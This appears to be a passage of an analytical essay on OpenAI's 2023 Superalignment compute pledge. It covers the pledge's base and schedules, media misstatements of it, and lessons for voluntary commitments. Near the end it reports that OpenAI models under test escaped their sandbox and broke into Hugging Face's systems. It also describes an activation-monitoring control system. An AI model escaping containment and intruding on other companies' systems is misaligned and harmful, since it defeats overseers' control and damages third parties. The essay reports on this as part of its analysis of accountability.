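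The New Yorker's sources may also have meant a share of something smaller than the whole fleet. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with a larger share for research in 2024. A researcher might take "the company's compute" to mean the compute that the research teams shared. If those teams had 60 percent of the 300 megawatts, 1 to 2 percent of their compute would be 1.8 to 3.6 megawatts. That might not be enough even for the third schedule, which required 2 or 4 megawatts at the start.

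### How growth shrinks the promised amount

If OpenAI owed a fixed 40 megawatts, or 20,600 H100-equivalents, it owed a smaller share of its compute every year.

| End of year | Capacity | 40 megawatts as a share | H100-equivalents | 20,600 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 20 percent | 103,000 | 20 percent |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 6.7 percent | 386,000 | 5.3 percent |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 2.1 percent | 1.74 million | 1.2 percent |

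The promised amount will probably keep shrinking as a share of OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The promised amount, 40 megawatts, would be less than 1 percent of that. The paper also mentions an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, the share would be about a third of 1 percent.

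Wiblin's sceptical listener worried about this in 2023 and was right about the direction. It also means that a percentage without a date is little help in judging whether OpenAI kept its promise. A team's 1.2 percent share of OpenAI's compute would have been the full promised amount at the end of 2025, but only about a tenth of it in May 2024.

The promise was hardest for OpenAI to keep in the early months. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes the company would have gained customers faster with more of it. By her figures, OpenAI was earning $2 billion a year with 200 megawatts at the end of 2023, so 20 percent of its compute, or 40 megawatts, corresponded very roughly to $400 million of annual revenue. That overstates the sales OpenAI would have lost by giving that compute to alignment, since much of its compute was used for research. Still, executives had a strong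 reason to delay delivery until the same amount of compute was a minor expense.

### Ten months out of 48

Four years from the announcement on 5 July 2023 is 5 July 2027. The Superalignment team existed for about ten of those 48 months, and a slow start would not by itself have prevented OpenAI from delivering all the promised computing power on time.

On the most demanding schedule, OpenAI owed 40 megawatts for 48 months, or 1,920 megawatt-months. At 3 to 6 megawatts for ten months, the team would have used 30 to 60 megawatt-months. OpenAI could have made up the rest by giving alignment about 49 megawatts, or around 8 percent of its capacity at the end of 2024, for the remaining 38 months.

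Even if OpenAI had delivered none of the promised computing power by December 2026, it could still provide all of it in the last seven months by setting aside about 274 megawatts. That is around 5 percent of the capacity outsiders expect it to have by the end of that year. The share would be closer to 2 percent in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do much more computation per watt.

The deadline is a real defence against the claim that OpenAI had already failed by May 2024, but a promise can be broken before it falls due. Contract lawyers call this anticipatory repudiation. If a builder who has until December to finish a house announces in March that he won't build it, the customer can complain immediately. The pledge wasn't a contract with the public, but the same reasoning applies. A company that planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would normally tell its researchers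 so, and would have little reason to keep refusing modest requests in the first. Kahn's sources described repeated refusals and said the team had never been told which schedule applied.

If Murati told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, as reported, she came close to repudiating it. The remark would also be strange, because the commitment was for a fixed amount that was quickly shrinking as a share of the company's compute. She may have been thinking of a fifth of everything OpenAI owned at the time, or she may not have expected the company's compute to triple every year. Mowshowitz quotes the New Yorker's account of the exchange as proof that the team "was always fake", which goes too far, because the remark is second-hand and the team did publish research.

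Compute delivered late might also have failed to serve its purpose. According to Leike, no method was ready to run at scale in 2023, which makes a modest allocation in the first year reasonable. But researchers find out which methods are worth scaling by running experiments, and Leike wanted most of those answers within two years. If the team couldn't get GPUs for the experiments, it might have nothing useful to run on a huge allocation in 2027.

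On balance, the refusals are better evidence of a broken promise than the percentage is, because a share of 1 or 2 percent in the first year is compatible with a schedule that leaves most of the computing power for later years.

### What else could count towards the 20 percent

All of these calculations compare the team's compute with the promised amount, but if OpenAI did not make the promise to the team, some compute used outside the team would count too.

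On that reading, OpenAI can no longer use the deadline as a defense, because disbanding the team ended any chance of giving it more compute. Six megawatts for ten months is about 3 percent of the 1,920 megawatt-months due on the first schedule, and an eighth of the 480 due on either of the others. The team's share satisfied the back-loaded schedule in the first year, but OpenAI still missed that schedule overall because the team no longer existed to receive the bulk of the compute in the fourth year.

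On the problem reading, computing power that other groups have used for superintelligence alignment since July 2023 also counts, and this could be a lot. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, as quoted in Mowshowitz's essay on the company's decision to slow some of its training. OpenAI wrote that month that it was improving the reward models that score its AI systems during training, and training the systems to be more honest about what they had done. Some of this work might qualify because OpenAI applies these techniques to its most capable models, although much of it is also part of making a product that behaves properly.

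Altman gave no amount. But 40 megawatts was only about 2 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and a well-funded alignment programme might use that much. OpenAI could therefore still devote the promised computing power to the alignment problem by July 2027, or could be well on its way, without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

The new monitoring system shows how much easier the promise is to keep under the company-wide reading. OpenAI now requires the system for tool use during reinforcement learning or evaluations by models at or above the level of its Sol model, and for all tool use by a stronger model, Astra. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which investigate what the model did and why. Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the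 inference being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it, according to The Next Web.

The monitoring figure is easily confused with the 2023 pledge because both are 20 percent, and some accounts blur what it is a percentage of, as happened with the pledge. When the academic Ethan Mollick described OpenAI as committing 20 percent of its "research inference compute" to monitoring, the OpenAI researcher roon joked, "superalignment achieved". Mollick's base was too large, since OpenAI was monitoring only some of that inference. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, was more careful and wrote that the figure "isn't 20% of all internal inference". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described an additional 20 percent burden on "aspects of training",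 which makes clear that the figure covers only part of the work but doesn't mention inference. Mowshowitz got the base right in one passage but later in the same essay wrote that OpenAI was devoting "20% of inference costs" to monitoring.

The monitoring could nevertheless account for a large part of the pledge if all safety work counts. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much power as the inference it covers, monitoring 200 megawatts of inference takes 40 megawatts, a fifth of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023. Supplying all 1,920 megawatt-months between the system's announcement in August 2026 and the July 2027 deadline would take about 180 megawatts of monitoring. OpenAI would then have to be monitoring about 900 megawatts of inference, roughly a sixth of the capacity forecast for the end of 2026. It may be monitoring far less. But on the company-wide reading, OpenAI could conceivably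 fulfil the whole promise with a system it built three years later to stop its own models from hacking other companies, without giving any more computing power to the research it had announced.

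## How the pledge became shorthand for broken promises

Most people who bring up the pledge today mention it in a single sentence, usually as an example of an AI company breaking its word about safety, without discussing its deadline or how many chips OpenAI had in 2023. Kahn invited this use in his original article by writing that the revelations cast doubt on whether anyone should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. He turned next to the dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice, in which OpenAI was also asking the public to take its word.

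Kahn gave readers enough detail to judge the accusation themselves. Later writers had less space, and in shortening the story they sometimes misstated what OpenAI had promised or who had accused it of what.

### The first week

Quartz repeated the story within days and was fairly careful. It credited Fortune's unnamed sources, kept the four-year timeframe and mentioned that OpenAI hadn't explained how to calculate the 20 percent. But it described the pledge as "20% of its computing power", without the words "secured to date". It also left out one of the three schedules that Kahn's source had listed, which put most of the compute in the fourth year. That was the only schedule on which OpenAI might still have been on time in May 2024.

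Shacknews, a video game news site, covered the accusation more briefly in *OpenAI reportedly failed to keep promise to control potentially dangerous AI*. The article kept the word "reportedly" and the unnamed sources, but omitted that the pledge covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time, to be used over four years. The headline would also lead a reader to think that OpenAI had guaranteed it would control AI, when it had promised computing power for research on controlling superintelligence.

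Other outlets were relying on a TechCrunch report from a few days earlier, which was based on one person from the team. TechCrunch cited that person for OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute, which hardly needed a confidential source because OpenAI had announced it publicly. The claim that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for compute did need one, but it came in the next sentence, which had no attribution of its own. Anyone who copied only that sentence therefore omitted the source.

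BTW Media, a small trade site, stated the refusals as fact and said Leike had cited "issues like the allocation problem" as reasons for leaving. Leike had complained of a shortage of compute but hadn't mentioned an allocation. The Blaze wrote that the missing compute had stopped the team from doing its job and that several members had resigned "as a result". Its subheading called the compute "promised funding", although OpenAI hadn't promised the team a particular sum of money.

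The day after Kahn's article came out, the law professor Peter Salib published a longer argument, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, on the legal website Lawfare. Salib (2024) used the pledge as evidence that OpenAI had once been serious about safety, since computing power was its main expense. He then asked why researchers who feared superintelligence would leave what was arguably the best place in the world to work on it. He didn't cite Fortune, and his reasoning didn't depend on whether the team had received the compute.

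Salib considered several innocent explanations. The researchers might not have believed in the danger, or OpenAI might have solved the problem or found that it couldn't build such powerful systems after all. But Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, so he didn't think they were clinging to an obsolete project. He concluded that OpenAI had probably abandoned safety for profit. The alternative was that the company had never been sincere about safety, in which case the pledge and its nonprofit structure were "bizarre pieces of performance art".

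Kahn's reporting casts doubt on the "no longer" in Salib's title. If the team never got close to its share, even while Sutskever was still on the board, OpenAI's support was weak from the beginning. But that doesn't prove the performance theory. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the danger and still given the GPUs to a product or the next model whenever they had to choose.

Salib also left out the word "sometimes" when he quoted Leike's complaint that the team had been "sailing against the wind … struggling for compute".

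### From news story to example

In August 2024, Altman posted that the 20 percent commitment still stood, which led to another round of articles. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* mentioned the accusation that OpenAI had broken the commitment. Windows Central did not mention the accusation and listed the 20 percent among Altman's "new safety updates", which made the year-old promise look like a new concession.

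In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team, which had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. The team's senior adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. In *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the journalist Garrison Lovely joked that OpenAI was compressing decades of corporate scandals into a year. His list of scandals included one sentence on Fortune's report that the Superalignment team never got the 20 percent of compute it was promised.

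Lovely credited the right source and didn't exaggerate its findings. But he used the pledge differently from Kahn, citing it alongside Leike's resignation and the exit agreements to support a claim about OpenAI's character. Readers of his article had no reason to ask what the 20 percent was a share of.

Brundage told colleagues that some of his team's projects would move to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI later closed that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026). Platformer opened its report with the reassignments and the team's origins, and didn't bring in the Superalignment pledge. This was sensible because, despite the similar name, the mission alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit humanity. Its closure may belong in a history of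 how OpenAI treats such teams, but it isn't evidence about how the company allocated computing power.

The pledge is also missing from some places where one would expect it. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a large collection of documents and press reports about OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project announced it in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The collection's front page refers to "broken commitments" and quotes Leike on "shiny products," but doesn't mention the 20 percent. Its main example is OpenAI's plan to remove a limit on investors' profits. Nolan's Fortune article on the collection, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), quotes the same phrase of Leike's and also leaves out the compute story, which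 had been a Fortune exclusive.

The New Yorker's investigation brought the pledge back into the news in April 2026 by supplying a second number. Writers could now compare 20 percent with 1 or 2 percent, which was much more striking than Kahn's "anything close to". Tech Brew put the two figures under the label "Safety on paper only". It then quoted an OpenAI representative's reply to The New Yorker's request to interview researchers working on existential safety: "That's not, like, a thing." The juxtaposition is damaging, but a confused reply in 2026 isn't evidence of how OpenAI divided its chips in 2023.

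Mowshowitz called the promise "massively broken" and accused OpenAI and Altman of trying to make people forget it. In 2023 he was one of the few to point out that the pledge covered only compute secured so far. He didn't repeat the point in 2026, although the New Yorker passage he quoted included "secured to date". Farrow and Marantz made a different mistake in that passage by writing that the announcement had pledged the compute to the team.

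The technology site The New Stack described the pledge as a sum of money in its headline, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI had promised a share of its compute, regardless of price, and the only valuation was Farrow and Marantz's own. The reported 1 to 2 percent is also a share rather than an amount spent.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, wrote about the same investigation in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* without citing the pledge. He focused on Altman's honesty and asked whether Altman should be able to decide alone to release a model that could help someone carry out a massive biological attack or cyberattack, and an old dispute over GPUs would have added little to that question.

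Critics often, but not always, cite the pledge as an example of a broken promise. It also appears in reference works such as Longterm Wiki, an online guide to AI risk, which lists among OpenAI's failures that the "20% compute allocation for safety research never fully materialized".

### Why people remember this promise

Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article includes a promise arguably more important than the computing pledge. The "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter committed the company to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, made preserving the clause his main safety demand during the 2019 investment deal with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could block any such merger.

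The Superalignment pledge is easier to cite than another OpenAI promise, which could have taken the company out of the race to build AGI but takes a paragraph to explain. The pledge has a single number, which anyone can look up in the announcement. The team had a memorable name, and the story has a clear ending because OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. One of the team's leaders also resigned in protest, which gave reporters someone to quote.

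The same features probably encouraged some of the mistakes. People remember "20 percent" more easily than "secured to date". Because the team had a name and was later dissolved, people naturally assume that OpenAI had promised the compute to the team. And since Leike was the best-known person to complain, readers and reporters easily credit him with accusations that others made anonymously.

### How the retellings changed the story

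The table compares nine accounts, all but one of them from between May 2024 and April 2026. Longterm Wiki's entry has no date.

| Account | Size of the promise | Four years | Recipient or purpose | Who it credits for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz, May 2024 | "20% of its computing power" | Kept | The team | Fortune's unnamed sources |
| Shacknews, May 2024 | "20 percent of its computing power" | Lost | Controlling dangerous AI | Fortune's unnamed sources |
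| The Blaze, May 2024 | "20% of the company's compute resources" | Lost | The team | TechCrunch |
| Salib, May 2024 | "20 percent of its computing resources" | Lost | The team | Leike, for a shortage only |
| The Decoder, August 2024 | "at least 20% of its computing resources" | Lost | Safety measures | Leike |
| Windows Central, August 2024 | "up to 20% of its computing resources" | Lost | Safety processes | No shortfall mentioned |
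| Lovely, October 2024 | "the 20 percent of compute" | Lost | The team | Fortune |
| Tech Brew, April 2026 | "a fifth of its computing power" | Lost | The team | The New Yorker |
| Longterm Wiki | "20% compute allocation" | Lost | Safety research | Nobody |

None of the nine said that the 20 percent applied only to the compute OpenAI had at the time of the pledge, and only Quartz mentioned the four years. Some journalists had already left out both details in 2023, so the omissions didn't start with Fortune's report, but Kahn didn't do much to prevent more of them. He included the limit on the 20 percent in three places and left it out in three others, including the headline and the photo caption, so a hurried reader would have seen the version without it first.

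OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Reports that leave out the date make the promise seem to grow with the company. OpenAI's capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a pledge of a fifth of its total capacity would have grown just as much. Leaving out the four years makes the whole amount seem due at once.

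Naming the team as the recipient also makes OpenAI look guiltier, because it rules out the defence that the company has until July 2027 to keep the pledge. Other writers made the opposite mistake, in OpenAI's favour, by saying the computing power was for safety in general, as the senators had done.

Windows Central wrote "up to" in place of Altman's "at least", which also helps OpenAI. The same article reported that Altman indicated the company was keeping its promises.

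Longterm Wiki states the shortfall as fact without saying that the claim comes from unnamed insiders. The insiders were probably right about the team, so the omission may have little effect on what readers believe. The larger problem is that readers can't tell from the entry how good the evidence is, or that it concerns one team rather than all of OpenAI's safety research. The word "fully" is also misleading because it suggests that most of the compute arrived, when the team reportedly received a small fraction of what was promised.

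The Decoder's error is harder to spot. It wrote in August 2024 that Leike had claimed OpenAI hadn't kept the 20 percent commitment, but his resignation posts don't mention the commitment. The Decoder had drawn that conclusion itself in May and may have confused its own words with his.

Leike co-led the team and wrote under his own name, so a reader who believed The Decoder would think that a senior executive had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the pledge, and that Fortune's unnamed sources had then confirmed it.

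### What the case shows about voluntary commitments

The pledge is a natural example for critics who think AI companies' voluntary commitments fail unless somebody measures them. OpenAI chose the wording itself but didn't define the 20 percent. Researchers whose requests for computing power it refused therefore couldn't show how much they should have received by then, and people outside the company knew even less.

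A measurable promise would have made the shortfall much harder to hide. Suppose OpenAI had promised ten million GPU-hours by July 2024 and published the total every quarter. If the team had received only half a million by the end of 2023, the shortfall would have been public in January, without anyone having to risk their job or equity to reveal it. The executives might still have refused the team's requests, but they would have had to explain why while there was time to catch up.

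One pledge can't establish a pattern, and this one is hard to generalise from because people disagree about what it required. Critics also chose it because it went badly. If a company made 20 promises and had a 10 percent chance of breaking each, there would be about an 88 percent chance that it broke at least one. With a 50 percent chance of breaking each, that would rise to almost 100 percent. Finding one broken promise therefore does very little to distinguish a fairly reliable company from an unreliable one. Someone would have to list all the company's promises and check how many it kept.

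OpenAI did keep some of its promises. Within days of Altman's promise in May 2024 to fix the exit paperwork, the company had released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. No court had ordered it to, but the press was paying close attention, and former employees knew whether they had received a release letter. This suggests that a voluntary commitment can work when outsiders can easily check it and breaking it would be embarrassing.

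Critics who want to show a pattern can point to other cases. *The OpenAI Files* describes how OpenAI once capped its investors' profits at 100 times their investment, so that the rest would go to humanity, and later announced plans to remove the cap. The evidence is better than for the compute pledge because OpenAI announced both the cap and the plan to remove it. In April 2025, the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, although it had committed at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish safety results for its most advanced models. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a "frontier" model, a term that, like the wording of the pledge, the company could interpret for itself.

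These cases make the criticism more convincing than the Superalignment pledge alone would, but they don't all involve the same failure. OpenAI changed the profit cap openly, with lawyers and investors involved, so better measurement wouldn't have preserved the cap. The compute pledge and the GPT-4.1 report fit the criticism more closely.

OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities are a somewhat more encouraging example. They are voluntary too, but they define a "critical" level of cyber risk, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems on its own. In August 2026 the company couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. The Next Web gives this as one of two reasons OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. The other was a breach in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face,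 a company that hosts AI models.

Some experts thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported their view that the models behind the July breach might already have crossed one of the company's own red lines. They could argue this because OpenAI had put the red line in writing, whereas nobody could say how much computing power the pledge required in the first year. But OpenAI is now rewriting the rules, and it could weaken its commitments when they begin to constrain it.

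Even legally binding commitments need to be checked. When OpenAI restructured, it made agreements with state attorneys general that were meant to preserve independent oversight by its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign that follows the restructuring, cites the Hugging Face breach as a warning sign that the nonprofit may not be exercising that oversight. The campaign is not neutral, but its complaint is plausible and would be hard to answer without evidence of what the nonprofit's board did.

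On balance, the Superalignment case is good evidence that when a company promises resources without defining them, setting a schedule or letting anyone check, the people relying on the promise can do little if the resources don't come. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies usually break voluntary commitments, or that OpenAI never intended to keep this one.

OpenAI attracted criticism over the pledge partly because it had given a number. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to invest "heavily" in safety. If critics exaggerate such pledges, the next company has a good reason to keep its promises vague. Quoting existing commitments correctly is therefore particularly important for anyone who wants more measurable ones.

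### A short version of the story

An accurate summary doesn't have to be long. It needs the date, especially now that OpenAI's monitoring system also has a cost of roughly 20 percent, measured against something else entirely. It also needs the base, the four years and the purpose of the compute, and it should make clear that the evidence comes from unnamed people and concerns one team. It can leave out Leike, the flex requests and the New Yorker's percentages:

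In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. Ten months later it disbanded the team leading that research. About six unnamed insiders told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.
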